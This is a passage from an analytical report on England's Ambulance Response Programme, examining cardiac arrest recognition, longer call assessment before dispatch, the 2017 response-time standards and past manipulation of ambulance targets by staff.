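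The researchers deliberately included some calls where the assessment might have gone wrong, so these problems may be less common in ordinary calls. They suggest handlers could briefly explain at the start that they need quick answers to a few questions. This would take a few seconds of every call, and a service would need to test whether it saved more time than it took.

Software can also detect cardiac arrests during calls. In a Copenhagen trial that Blomberg and colleagues published in 2021, a machine-learning program analysed 169,049 emergency calls live and flagged 5,242 as possible arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert for a random half of the flagged calls. They recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers were already recognising most of the arrests that the program found, which left little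 room for improvement. Only about one in eight of the flagged calls was an arrest, so false alarms were much the same problem as with the opening questions. The program was also far less capable than current language models, which might do better on the calls that people miss.

### London's 30 seconds and the 272 lives

The most widely publicised benefit of the opening questions came from London's ambulance service, which uses AMPDS and added the questions in January 2017. It compared the six months before with the four months after. The share of possible cardiac arrests identified early rose from 45% to 75%, and the average time from call connection to identification fell from 65 seconds to 35. The time until the dispatcher allocated a vehicle fell by a similar amount.

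Turner and colleagues used this to estimate how many lives the questions could save across England. Crews treated 28,729 cardiac arrests a year, and 2,269 of the patients (7.9%) survived. The researchers took the finding that survival rises by 24% for each minute saved and halved it to 12% for half a minute, which would mean 272 more survivors a year.

Halving the figure causes only a small error. Applying the 24% to the odds of survival gives about 235 lives. The choice of study matters much more, and the English estimate's confidence interval alone runs from about 40 to 445 lives.

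| Calculation | Extra survivors a year |
|---|---|
| As published | 272 |
| Same effect, applied to the odds of survival | 235 |
| Japanese estimate of the effect of a minute | 100 |
| Japanese estimate, only for the 68.2% of arrests caught at the first step | 70 |

All four rows assume that the ambulance arrives half a minute sooner, which the London audit did not measure. NHS England nevertheless told the health secretary in a July 2017 letter that ambulances were reaching cardiac arrests in London 30 seconds faster, and put the national benefit at up to 250 lives a year. Allocating a vehicle earlier gets it there earlier only if a suitable one is free and would otherwise have been standing still.

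Recognising a cardiac arrest sooner may not bring an ambulance sooner. In Yorkshire, the average time taken to code a call as a cardiac arrest fell from 71 seconds in October 2016 to 62 in February 2017, but Turner and colleagues found no change in the trend of response times for these calls after the new categories came in. Rising demand and longer queues at hospitals may have cancelled out a real gain. Shortages can still outweigh quick recognition. According to NHS England, the average Category 1 response in July 2026 was eight minutes, and the service has not met its seven-minute standard since April 2021.

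London was also a poor guide to the rest of the country. Before the change, its handlers were identifying only 17% of Red 1 calls early, so it had a lot to gain. The South West had been using a similar system for over four years, and several other services had started in October 2015, so their patients already had whatever benefit the questions bring. Turner and colleagues found no reduction in the time taken to allocate a vehicle to Red 1 calls across the first group of ARP pilots. They called for further research on whether other services could match London and whether ambulances would arrive sooner.

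The estimate leaves out the important benefit of earlier chest compressions, which a handler can start explaining to the caller once they recognise a cardiac arrest. Deakin, England and Diffey (2017), in *Ambulance telephone triage using 'NHS Pathways' to identify adult cardiac arrest*, write that correct identification trebles survival, through bystander CPR as well as immediate dispatch. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, since easily recognised arrests may differ from others in ways that affect survival. Even so, starting compressions half a minute sooner could help at least as much as the ambulance arriving half a minute sooner.

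A national gain of several dozen lives a year is easier to defend than 272, though the evidence is too thin to rule out a much smaller number or a larger one. The questions would be worth asking even at the lower figure because they take only seconds, and without them the longer assessment would delay help for the patients who most need it quickly.

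## Taking longer to assess before sending help

Before the ARP, services had a strong reason to send a vehicle before anyone knew what was wrong with the patient. The clock for a Red 2 call started no later than 60 seconds after the call connected, even if the handler was still asking questions. Professor Willett told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017) that at 60 seconds the dispatch desk had no choice but to send an ambulance with lights and sirens, even if the caller was an old woman downstairs trying to describe what was wrong with her husband upstairs.

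Dispatchers often sent several vehicles to one patient because they couldn't tell which would arrive first in city traffic, and then cancelled the rest. The National Audit Office counted 3.7 million vehicles that trusts sent and then stood down in 2015-16, when crews attended 6.6 million incidents. One trust stood a vehicle down in 4% of incidents and another in 46%, so local habits probably mattered a good deal. A cancelled vehicle was soon free again, but by then it might be farther from the next patient.

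Under the ARP's Dispatch on Disposition, the dispatcher waits to send help unless the opening questions mark a call as life-threatening. The wait ends when the software produces a code (the disposition) or a time limit runs out.

Suppose two Red 2 calls arrive a minute apart, with two free vehicles nearby. Under the 60-second rule, the dispatcher sends both to the first caller, and the second caller gets a vehicle from 12 minutes away. If the dispatcher holds both vehicles for another 90 seconds, the handler may find that the first caller needs only one of them. The other can then reach the second caller in six minutes. The first patient waits 90 seconds longer, but the second gets help about six minutes sooner. If plenty of vehicles were idle, the wait would delay help for the first patient without benefiting anyone else.

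Willett recommended pilots to the health secretary in January 2015, in NHS England's *Clinical review of ambulance responses in England* (2015). Call handlers would get up to 120 seconds, on top of the existing 60, to assess a call before sending help. He proposed this because the South West had already tried giving handlers more time. He had also considered moving some conditions out of Red 2 and tightening the rule on which vehicles counted towards the 19-minute standard, but both would have taken too long to help with that winter's surge in demand.

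### Comparing pilot and control services

London and the South West started with a 180-second limit in February 2015. Four more services (North East, South Central, West Midlands and Yorkshire) joined in October 2015. The other four large regional services kept the 60-second rule until October 2016 and acted as controls. Turner and colleagues collected weekly figures from all ten, going back to October 2014.

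Their main analysis tested whether the pilot services changed in October 2015 in a way that the controls did not. If a measure fell by three points in the controls and rose by two in the pilots, the estimated effect would be five points. The statistical model allowed for a sudden step, a change in the weekly trend, or both. It adjusted for the season, the underlying trend, the numbers of calls and incidents, and the hours crews lost at hospitals. The comparison ended in April 2016, when the first services switched to new call categories.

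The researchers ran the analysis with and without London and the South West. The results below exclude both unless stated otherwise, because London was making other changes at the time, the South West changed its time limit repeatedly, and both had only four months of earlier data.

This design is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because demand and hospital queues were growing across the country. But nobody assigned services to the two groups at random, and with only four in each, an unrelated change in one or two could look like an effect of the scheme. When Turner and colleagues examined the pilot services separately, most measures moved in different directions in different places. They also tested 30 measures, so one or two could easily show a statistically significant change by chance.

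### What improved and what got worse

Green 2 in this table is the group of less urgent calls that all ten services used for patients who needed a visit. The count includes only the services' own vehicles, so it leaves out volunteers.

| Measure | Change compared with the control services (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes of clock start | Up 6.6 percentage points (3.4 to 9.8) |
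| Red 2 wait that one patient in 20 exceeded, from call connect | 167 seconds shorter (60 to 273), with a further fall of 8 seconds a week |
| Vehicles allocated per incident | Down 0.10 for Red 1, 0.06 for Red 2 and 0.12 for Green 2 |
| Median time from call connect to allocating a vehicle, Red 2 | 60 seconds longer (48 to 71) |
| Median time from call connect to allocating a vehicle, Green 2 | 288 seconds longer (176 to 399) |
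| Median time from call connect to arrival, Red 2 | No significant change |
| Median time from call connect to arrival, Green 2 | 149 seconds longer (8 to 291) |
| Share of calls closed by telephone | No significant change |

The time limit for assessing calls rose by two minutes, but the typical Red 2 allocation came only one minute later because handlers often reached a disposition before the limit. Green 2 allocations came almost five minutes later, a delay too long for the extra questioning alone to explain. Turner and colleagues suggest that dispatchers now knew which calls were Red 2 and served those first, so Green 2 patients waited longer.

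Some of the improvement elsewhere therefore came at the expense of Green 2 patients. Research on individual conditions suggests that an extra two and a half minutes matters little for most of them, though anyone in pain had to bear it for longer. NHS South, Central and West's *Ambulance Response Programme (ARP) Impact Assessment*, written for the bodies that pay for ambulance services, notes that Green 2 included drug overdoses and possible broken hips. It also says that the longest Green 2 waits grew, but the Sheffield results show no significant change in the wait that one in 20 Green 2 patients exceeded.

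Red 1 calls were supposed to be unaffected, but dispatchers took about 12 seconds longer to allocate vehicles to them (interval 6 to 17). Turner and colleagues think the new opening questions may be the reason. The median arrival time for Red 1 did not change significantly, and the longest waits were getting shorter. If ambulances had also arrived 12 seconds later, the odds of surviving a cardiac arrest would have fallen by about 2%, based on the Japanese estimate.

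The clearest disappointment was that longer assessment did not increase telephone-only care in the controlled comparison, although 42% of control room staff in the pilot services believed that it had. Supporters had expected that more time for questions would let staff resolve more calls without sending anyone. Results from the first pilot seemed to support this. NHS England's statisticians reported that the South West closed 11.4% of calls by telephone in February 2015, when its rate had always been below 8% before November 2014. But the pilot began only on 10 February, and the statisticians' wording suggests that the rise had started earlier.

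A shortage of clinicians is a plausible explanation. With more time, a call handler can identify patients who may not need an ambulance, but a nurse or paramedic in the control room often still has to advise them, and the South West had trouble recruiting these clinicians. Turner and colleagues also suggest that patients were sicker that winter, which is less convincing because the services used as controls faced the same winter.

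Services reported no serious incidents that they attributed to the scheme. They investigated one delayed response and blamed the call taker's actions. Patients whom staff had advised by telephone or treated at home were no more likely to contact the service again. These findings are reassuring, but Willett went too far when he told the Public Accounts Committee that the programme had followed 10 million calls "through to outcome". Turner and colleagues list the lack of any detailed assessment of patient outcomes as a major limitation of their evaluation.

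### The effect of a later clock start

The eight-minute target ran from clock start, and in the pilot services the clock could start up to two minutes later than before. For example, a Red 2 patient's ambulance might arrive nine and a half minutes after the call connects. If the clock starts at 60 seconds, the recorded response is eight and a half minutes and misses the target. If it starts at 150 seconds, the recorded response is seven minutes and meets the target, although the patient has waited just as long.

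Richard Bacon, the committee's deputy chair, asked Willett whether the NHS was "just moving the goalposts" because it was missing its targets. Willett replied that this did not interest him as a clinician, and that the idea had come from ambulance clinicians. His answer may explain the motive, but it doesn't show whether the measured improvement was real.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the later clock start gave the pilot services no advantage and that the 6.6-point gain was real. Under the old rules, a control room could send a vehicle as soon as it had an address, before the clock started. The pilot services lost that head start because they held their vehicles until the assessment was complete or 180 seconds had passed.

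The pilot services could not simply send vehicles as early as before and start the clock later. If vehicles left a minute later and the typical arrival time stayed the same, the services must have wasted less time between allocation and arrival. Two likely reasons are that the first vehicle allocated under the old system was often not the one that reached the patient, and that a nearby vehicle was more often free once fewer were sent to each call. The study did not test either explanation.

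But the typical Red 2 patient did not get help any sooner. The efficiency gain offset the extra time spent on assessment, and the score on the target improved because the clock started later. The 6.6-point improvement therefore does not mean that an extra 6.6% of patients had a responder within eight minutes of calling.

The way calls were coded also made the pilot services' results look worse. In services that use NHS Pathways, if a crew arrived before the handler had finished the questions, the call got a special code that counted as Red 2. These responses were often quick, and they became rarer once dispatchers waited longer before sending help. NHS South, Central and West calls the effect a "technical loss of performance". The South West's Red 2 score fell for this reason early in its pilot.

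The size of the gain is also uncertain. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation Report on Dispatch on Disposition* (2016), a letter to a health minister, put it at 2.5% to 2.9% after six months. The final estimate was more than twice as large but covers almost the same months, so much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers analysed the data.

The fall in the longest Red 2 waits is better evidence that patients benefited. Turner and colleagues measured these waits from call connect, so starting the clock later could not shorten them. When the analysis included London and the South West, the sudden drop of 167 seconds disappeared, but the waits still fell by about 13 seconds a week compared with the controls. Long waits tend to happen when no vehicle is free, which is when avoiding unnecessary dispatches should help most.

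### The 10,243 vehicles a week

Turner and colleagues estimated how many allocations the scheme could avoid across England each week by multiplying the average number of weekly incidents by the fall in allocations per incident.

| Call category | Incidents a week | Fall in allocations per incident | Allocations freed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 3,570 | 0.10 | 357 |
| Red 2 | 64,995 | 0.06 | 3,900 |
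| Green 2 | 49,883 | 0.12 | 5,986 |
| Total | 118,448 | | 10,243 |

More than half of the saving comes from Green 2 calls, the group whose patients waited longer. The total also depends on which ambulance services the analysis includes. With London and the South West included, the reductions are 0.11, 0.05 and 0.09, and the same calculation gives a saving of about 8,100. The figure in the 2016 letter to the minister was 8,140.

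Each allocation freed means that, on one occasion, a vehicle was available that would otherwise have been on its way to a call. It does not equal an ambulance shift, or even a full job. The benefit depends on how long the vehicle would have been tied up, which the study did not measure.

The number of vehicles that reached the scene fell by only 0.06 per Red 1 incident and 0.02 per Green 2 incident, and did not change significantly for Red 2. Applied to the same weekly totals, those reductions come to about 1,200 vehicles, which suggests that the other 9,000 or so would have been cancelled on the way.

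Suppose each cancelled vehicle would have lost five minutes, and each surplus vehicle that arrived would have lost half an hour. The weekly saving would then be about 1,360 vehicle-hours. Treating the 10,243 allocations as complete jobs would give 16,600 hours, about 12 times as many, because a complete job took an average of 88 minutes for a Red call and 104 for a Green one in 2015-16. Services lost 606,000 hours at hospitals in 2016, or roughly 11,700 a week. On these assumptions, Dispatch on Disposition recovers about an eighth as much time as is lost to hospital delays. That is useful for a change that needs no new vehicles, but it could not make up for the hospital delays of a bad winter.

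In a July 2017 letter for NHS England, Keogh wrote that the whole programme, including the new categories, would free up to 15,000 responses a week and give up to 750,000 patients a year an immediate response instead of a place in a queue. Fifteen thousand a week is 780,000 a year, so the claim seems to count nearly every freed response as a patient who no longer has to queue. But a freed vehicle helps only if someone is waiting for it, and Turner and colleagues had warned that the number of extra responses would depend on how services used the vehicles and for how long.

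Most staff reported fewer wasted journeys. In the Sheffield survey, 68% of control room staff said they could now send multiple vehicles less often, and 64.5% of road crews thought they were being stood down less, though the other 35.5% thought it was happening more. Some dispatchers found it frustrating to hold a vehicle back when they felt sure a call would turn out to be Red, and some crews complained of driving the wrong way while they waited for a decision.

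### Choosing 240 seconds

A longer limit lets handlers finish assessing more calls, but delays help for any seriously ill patient whose condition is hard to recognise. To look for the best balance, Turner and colleagues first measured how long assessments took. The table shows what percentage of calls had a final code by each time.

| Calls | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 180 seconds | 240 seconds | 300 seconds |
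|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South West, Red 1 | 19.9 | 65.8 | 86.3 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| South West, Red 2 | 5.2 | 31.9 | 55.8 | 71.6 | 81.2 |
| Yorkshire, all Red | 9.7 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| London, all Red | 2.1 | 42.2 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 95.8 |
| Yorkshire, Green | 8.4 | 48.7 | 80.5 | 91.9 | 95.7 |

Handlers in London and Yorkshire had finished assessing fewer than one in ten Red calls by the old cutoff of 60 seconds. Extending the limit from 180 to 240 seconds lets them finish another 9 to 14 of every 100, while a further minute adds only 3 to 5. The researchers took this as a reason to stop at 240 seconds.

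Turner (2017) reports in the slides *The Ambulance Response Programme* that more than 75% of calls had a code by 180 seconds and more than 90% by 240. This is true of London and Yorkshire, which use AMPDS, but not of Red 2 calls in the South West, where the figures come from NHS Pathways. At 240 seconds, 28% of those calls still had no code, so dispatchers would still be sending vehicles to them without a full assessment.

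Each extra minute of waiting gives a code to fewer calls, but it also delays fewer calls, which weakens the argument from diminishing returns. Of every 100 Red 2 calls in the South West, 44 have no code at 180 seconds, and waiting another minute gives a code to 16 of them (36%). At 240 seconds, 28 have no code, and one more minute gives a code to almost ten of them (34%). In London, the share of waiting calls that get a code falls only from 60% in the fourth minute to 54% in the fifth.

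The case for the 240-second limit therefore depends more on the patients whose calls are still being assessed after four minutes. These calls are often complicated, and a few of the patients may be in serious danger that the questions have not yet revealed. Services using AMPDS also have so few of these calls that sending a vehicle to each would guard against that danger while using little capacity.

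The South West also tried the longer limits in practice, moving from 180 to 240 seconds in October 2015, to 300 in December and back to 240 at the end of February 2016. Most of the benefits had already appeared at 180. At 240, handlers completed more assessments in time and slightly fewer vehicles arrived at each Red 1 incident. At 300, the service reached fewer Red patients within 19 minutes, and the longest Red 2 waits and typical Green 2 waits began to grow week by week.

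That is evidence against 300 seconds, but not strong evidence. Only one service tried it, for about 12 weeks in the middle of winter, when ambulance performance usually gets worse. Turner and colleagues adjusted for the season, but their data included only one earlier winter, and the South West had introduced Dispatch on Disposition partway through that winter. They therefore could not reliably separate the effect of the extra minute from the effect of winter.

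In July 2017, Keogh recommended allowing four minutes to assess all but the most urgent calls before sending help. The controlled comparison had tested three minutes. Its results are good evidence for waiting longer than one minute, but the choice of four minutes over three is based mainly on the assessment times and one service's experience.

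## Setting targets that reward the right response

Four minutes of questions help a dispatcher judge which vehicle a patient needs. But under the old target, a service scored better by sending whichever vehicle could arrive first. The ARP therefore also changed the response standards, including the rule about which arrival stopped the clock.

### Stopping the clock

If a stroke patient was 20 minutes from the nearest ambulance, the service could still meet the eight-minute target by sending a paramedic on a motorbike who arrived in six. The patient didn't leave for hospital any sooner, and the paramedic couldn't help anyone else until the ambulance came.

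According to NHS England's July 2017 letter to the health secretary, a quarter of patients who needed hospital treatment were first reached by a vehicle that could not take them there. Keogh called the rest of their wait hidden, because the eight-minute target measured only the first responder's arrival, whether the ambulance came two minutes later or 40. The separate 19-minute transport standard covered only Red patients. Turner (2017) lists long waits for a transporting vehicle among the results of the targets, along with services using fast single-paramedic cars to stop the clock.

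Some of those first responders gave useful treatment, but a service got the same credit for sending one to a patient who only needed a lift to hospital.

The target also encouraged services to send several vehicles to one patient, as the National Audit Office found in 2017. According to the 2017 letter, one in four ambulances was stood down before it reached the scene. In 2011 the head of the National Audit Office had already warned that multiple responses added up to millions of unnecessary journeys.

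### One target in four countries

All four UK countries adopted the target of reaching 75% of category A calls within eight minutes, but only England punished failure in public. From 2002 to 2005 every English ambulance trust received an annual rating of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive could lose their job.

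Bevan and Hamblin treat this difference as a natural experiment. England met the target on average from 2003, while Wales and Scotland stayed below 60% and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005-06. The Welsh government lowered its target to 65% and then to 60%, and the ambulance service missed both of those too. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the Welsh results, since the Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England.

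Some of England's reported success was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, found that staff had altered response times in about a third of English trusts. The number of responses normally declines gradually as the times get longer, but in these trusts it dropped suddenly after eight minutes. The inspectors used the pattern between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many responses should have taken between 8:01 and 9:00, and in most of the suspect trusts the real number was outside the plausible range. One trust had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded the times they wrote down, not because they had cheated.

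The inspectors estimated that even the largest alterations raised a trust's score by at most 6%. Reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real.

That is probably right, but the test could detect only one kind of misreporting. The share of emergency calls put in category A varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose or changed a call's category according to whether they could reach the patient in time, though the inspectors found firm evidence of this only once. Some trusts also started the clock late. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *Taking Healthcare to the Patient 2* (2011) gives a national score of 74.0% for 2005-06 but notes that the 31 services had not all measured it the same way.

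Wiltshire's ambulance service continued to cheat after inspectors found it to be one of the worst offenders. Its control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Staff could also meet the target honestly but in ways that harmed patients. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Less urgent calls counted for less in the star ratings, and performance on them got worse. Between 2001-02 and 2003-04, the number of trusts meeting the category A target rose from 13 to 22, while the number meeting the 14- or 19-minute standard for categories B and C fell from 18 to 11.

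### The 2017 standards

The government authorised new standards across England on 13 July 2017, in a statement that Parallel Parliament (2017) reproduces. The table gives them as they appear in NHS England's letter. The 90th percentile is the time within which nine in ten patients should get a response.

| Category | Share of calls | Mean | 90th percentile | Maximum assessment time before the clock starts | What stops the clock |
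|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 7 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 seconds | Arrival of the first responder the service sent |
| 2 | 48% | 18 minutes | 40 minutes | 240 seconds | Arrival of the transporting vehicle, or of the first responder if the patient needs no transport |
| 3 | 34% | None | 120 minutes | 240 seconds | Same as Category 2 |
| 4 | 10% | None | 180 minutes | 240 seconds | Arrival of the transporting vehicle, for patients who need transport |

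The clock starts when the handler identifies the problem, the dispatcher sends a vehicle, or four minutes have passed since the call connected, whichever comes first. A Category 2 patient with a recorded response time of 18 minutes may therefore have waited up to 22 minutes after the call connected.

For the first time since Red and Green were introduced, every category had a national time limit. The limits seem to be based partly on what services could manage, as well as on what patients needed. According to Turner and colleagues, all three services in the trials had reached 90% of Category 1 patients within 13 minutes, so the 15-minute standard was less demanding than what they were already achieving.

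### Ten response times

In this invented example, eight patients live in a town and two in outlying villages. To improve its score, the service moves a vehicle from the villages to a standby point between the town's busiest districts. The table shows how many minutes each patient waits.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I (village) | J (village) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
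| After | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 22 | 27 |

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached within eight minutes | 50% | 80% |
| Mean | 7.8 minutes | 10.2 minutes |
| 90th percentile (ninth of the ten times) | 12 minutes | 22 minutes |

The service used to miss its target under the old measure and now meets it, but six patients wait longer and only three wait less. The town's patients still wait 53 minutes in total, while the two villagers wait an extra 24 minutes between them. The service has got worse by both new measures.

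The mean is harder to manipulate because it counts every minute of every response equally. Under the old target, a minute mattered only if it moved a response across the eight-minute limit. If staff at a service with 1,000 calls changed 60 records from eight and a half minutes to eight, the share reached within eight minutes would rise by six percentage points, but the mean would fall by less than two seconds.

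With a mean alone, a service could offset one very long wait by saving a little time on many others. The 90th percentile limits how often it can do that. But a 90th percentile target of 40 minutes is the same kind of standard as the old one, since it requires 90% of responses to arrive within 40 minutes. It therefore has the same weakness, though for fewer patients. If patient J waited 57 minutes instead of 27, the 90th percentile would still be 22 minutes, but the mean would rise to 13.2 minutes.

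Categories 3 and 4 have no standard for the mean. A service comfortably meeting the Category 3 standard could let someone who has already waited two hours wait two more and still meet it. NHS England publishes the average waits for both categories, so outsiders can at least see whether they are getting longer.

The national 90th percentile can also hide bad local results, because statisticians calculate it by averaging the figures from each trust. If half of England's patients lived in areas where everyone waited ten minutes and the rest where everyone waited 30, the published figure would be 20 minutes, even though half of all patients had waited longer.

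Neither measure prevents staff from starting the clock late or putting a call in the wrong category. A service could even lower its average Category 1 response time by putting calls it can reach quickly into that category.

NHS England told the health secretary that the new system would significantly reduce the difference in response times between urban and rural areas. The trial results were less clear. The longest rural waits became shorter in two of the three services, but NHS South, Central and West notes that on many measures urban patients were already waiting longer than rural ones, contrary to the usual assumption.

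### Waiting for a vehicle that can carry the patient

In Categories 2 to 4, a service can no longer stop the clock by sending a motorbike to someone who needs to go to hospital. Category 1 is different because any responder with a defibrillator can start the most important treatment. Category 1 also has a separate measure for when the transporting vehicle arrives. In July 2026, the first responder took eight minutes on average and the transporting vehicle took nine minutes 41 seconds, according to NHS England, so the typical gap is now short.

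The rule gives dispatchers a good reason to send an ambulance at the start, but they often can't tell who will need one. Turner and colleagues found that the call software was poor at separating patients who would need transport from those who wouldn't. In July 2026 crews took about 64% of the patients they visited to hospital or another place of care. Sending an ambulance to everyone avoids the need for a second vehicle, but more than a third of those ambulances wouldn't be needed for transport.

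The programme also needs more ambulances. Some services had invested heavily in single-paramedic cars to meet the eight-minute target, whereas an ambulance needs a crew of two. NHS South, Central and West warned of new spending on vehicles, fuel and staff, but could not estimate a national cost because the services differed too much. The ARP's planning groups left each region to work out its own needs.

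An ambulance takes two staff and a car takes one, so a service that runs more ambulances with the same staff has fewer vehicles, and the nearest vehicle is usually farther away. If vehicles and patients are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest vehicle is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of vehicles. Twelve staff could run eight cars and two ambulances, or four cars and four ambulances. The second arrangement puts the nearest ambulance 29% closer on average but the nearest vehicle of any kind 12% farther away, which helps a stroke patient and harms someone in cardiac arrest. Real services choose where to park their vehicles, which may make the effect smaller but doesn't remove the trade-off.

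The West Midlands service reported that the change was worthwhile. It cut average responses per incident from 1.3 to 1.1 and calculated that it could handle 10% more demand with 4% fewer resources. Its response times for the most urgent calls got worse at first, which NHS South, Central and West attributes to the reorganisation. The service had a favourable starting point, so other services could not count on the same savings.

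Under the new clock rule, the recorded response time can also depend on whether the patient goes to hospital. Suppose a paramedic in a car reaches a Category 2 patient after ten minutes, and the nearest ambulance would take 50. The recorded time is ten minutes if the paramedic treats the patient at home, but 50 if the patient goes to hospital. A service under pressure could improve its figures by leaving more people at home, including some who should have gone to hospital.

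### From the call to the treatment

Patients with a heart attack or stroke still have to wait for treatment after the right ambulance arrives, so Keogh's letter proposed standards that run from the 999 call to the treatment. By 2022, 90% of patients with the most urgent kind of heart attack were to have the blocked artery opened within 150 minutes. For stroke, 90% were to receive the clot-dissolving drug, or a first brain scan if the drug was unsuitable, within 180 minutes. NHS England estimated that 75% of stroke patients were already treated or scanned in that time.

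Sending a motorbike isn't enough to meet either standard, and neither gives crews a reason to choose the nearest hospital over a specialist centre that can treat the patient sooner. But the ambulance service and the hospital share responsibility for the result, so each can blame the other for a failure.

For heart attack patients in January 2026, the average time from the call to the insertion of the balloon catheter was two hours 35 minutes, according to NHS England. The 90th percentile was three hours 32 minutes, about an hour longer than the heart attack standard allows. These were the slowest figures since December 2024, though those for October 2025 were only slightly better, at two hours 26 minutes and three hours 19 minutes.

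Most of the deterioration has happened before patients reach hospital. HQIP's *MINAP at a Glance* (2026), a summary of the national heart attack audit, reports that the time from call to hospital door rose from 58 minutes in 2010/11 to 80 in 2019/20. The time from call to balloon rose less, from 110 minutes to 126, so hospitals probably became a little quicker. By De Luca's estimate of the effect of delay, an extra 22 minutes before hospital means about three more deaths within a year for every 1,000 patients with a 6% risk of dying.

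The trend continued after the standard was introduced. *Rising system delays in STEMI reperfusion* (2026), an analysis of UK audit data on 300,939 patients, found that the share treated within 150 minutes of the call fell from 69.7% to 54.7% between 2014 and 2024. The typical time inside the hospital hardly changed. Fewer patients also had their artery opened within 12 hours, but after adjusting for calendar year, the analysis found no clear link between that decline and the longer delays.

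The timing figures also leave some patients out. In October 2025 they covered 855 people, while ambulance services reported taking 1,796 people with this kind of heart attack to hospital, according to NHS England. The two counts come from different records, so the difference doesn't show exactly how many patients are missing.

Stroke is harder to judge because the published figures are averages. NHS England reports that in March 2026 patients took an average of one hour 28 minutes to reach hospital, then another 70 minutes to have a scan or 60 to receive the drug. The total is about two and a half hours, within the 180-minute limit, but an average doesn't show whether 90% of patients met it. If the slowest stroke patients are as far behind the average as the slowest heart attack patients are behind theirs, the 90th percentile is about three and a half hours, and the service is missing this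 standard too.

Keogh also cited a one-minute improvement in stroke responses in the West Midlands as a benefit of the trials. If ten minutes of delay leaves one more patient in 200 with a significant disability, one minute changes the outcome for about one in 2,000.

### Measures closer to the patient's outcome

Bevan and Hamblin suggested checking response times against an outcome, such as how often crews restore a pulse after cardiac arrest. If a service reported much faster responses but revived no more patients, inspectors would have reason to look at its records. The comparison would work best over a year or more, since one service's monthly results vary so much by chance.

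The PhOEBE research programme (Prehospital Outcomes for Evidence Based Evaluation) looked for measures that would cover more of an ambulance service's patients. *Developing new ways of measuring the quality and impact* (Turner, Siriwardena and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team began with 72 measures from earlier research and policy documents, of which 29 concerned time and only nine concerned the effect of care on patients. The team then consulted ambulance staff, researchers, patients and the public. Patients and the public still wanted response times measured, but they also chose the time to definitive care, pain relief, correct prioritisation, treatment that follows guidelines, and survival.

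The team linked ambulance records from Yorkshire and the East Midlands to hospital and death records and built six measures. Two of them were response time and the average change in patients' pain scores. The table gives the results for the other four, adjusted for differences between patients. Ranges show the variation between local areas.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Serious emergencies identified correctly during the 999 call | 61% |
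| Decisions not to take a patient to hospital that were potentially inappropriate | 5% to 10% |
| Patients taken to an emergency department who needed no treatment or tests there | 1.7% to 19.2% |
| Patients with a serious emergency who survived to hospital admission | 89.5% to 96.4% |

If call handlers miss about four in ten serious emergencies, as the 61% figure suggests, a service can meet its response-time standard for urgent calls while some of its sickest patients wait in a lower category. The data predate the 2017 categories, so the proportion may be different now. The second measure would help to catch a service that was leaving people at home to improve its response times.

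None of the six measures is ready to replace a response-time standard. Linking the records was slow and difficult, and the researchers never tested the measures in use because the data were delayed. The results also depend on other services. A crew may take someone to an emergency department unnecessarily because no local doctor is available at night, and survival to admission depends partly on the emergency department's care.

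England's monthly statistics still include few patient outcomes. The *Ambulance Quality Indicators Clinical Outcomes for April 2026* (2026) cover survival after cardiac arrest, but for heart attack and stroke they mainly record how long treatment took. For older people whom crews leave at home after a fall, they record whether the crew completed a recommended set of checks, which happened in 57.9% of cases in March 2026. PhOEBE's pain measure would add whether a person with a broken hip was in less pain after the crew treated them, which none of these figures covers.

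## Keeping the categories useful when demand exceeds supply

Part of the case for adopting the new categories in 2017 was a claim that the trials had covered 14 million emergency calls without harming anyone. That number shows how much data the researchers had, not how well anyone checked for harm. In the University of Sheffield's account of how its research influenced policy, *Major policy change to improve ambulance response and efficiency in the NHS*, the 14 million are the calls analysed to evaluate longer assessment. English services were taking about nine million calls a year, so 14 million is roughly every call in the country during the 18 months of that study. The total therefore seems to include calls to services used as controls, and calls that most of the pilot services took before they changed anything.

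The finding of no harm came from the ambulance services themselves. According to Turner and colleagues, the services submitted weekly safety reports after checking incidents logged by staff, investigating serious incidents, auditing calls and reviewing cardiac arrests.

These checks could easily miss harm spread thinly across many patients. Suppose 10,000 stroke patients eligible for the clot-dissolving drug each wait ten minutes longer. On the earlier estimate, about 50 more would end up with a significant disability. But roughly two-thirds of patients who get the drug within three hours have a significant disability anyway, so nobody could pick out the 50 harmed by the delay.

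Turner and colleagues thought it was too early to say that the new categories were the right model, and a controlled comparison became much harder once every service had switched. The York study of crew sickness ends in 2018 and does not compare the old and new systems.

Survival after cardiac arrest is the most useful national outcome to follow, and it has not got worse. NHS England reported that 263 of 2,711 resuscitated patients (9.7%) in November 2025 were alive after 30 days, compared with 7.9% in the figures behind the estimate of 272 lives. The two figures define survival differently, and bystanders may be helping more than they used to, so the increase doesn't show that the categories saved anyone. It is weak evidence against a large hidden loss of life among these patients, and it doesn't cover stroke or sepsis.

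### Response times since 2017

Before the pandemic, the services came close to the new standards, with Category 1 responses averaging around seven minutes and Category 2 responses between 20 and 25. The University of Sheffield reports that by July 2020 nine in ten Category 1 patients had a response within 13 minutes. It also reports that every regional service now met the standard for the most serious calls, compared with only one in ten before.

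That comparison overstates the improvement, because the old target covered half of all calls and the new one covers about a tenth. A better sign of improvement is that 93% of patients who needed to go to hospital got the right vehicle first time, up from about 80%.

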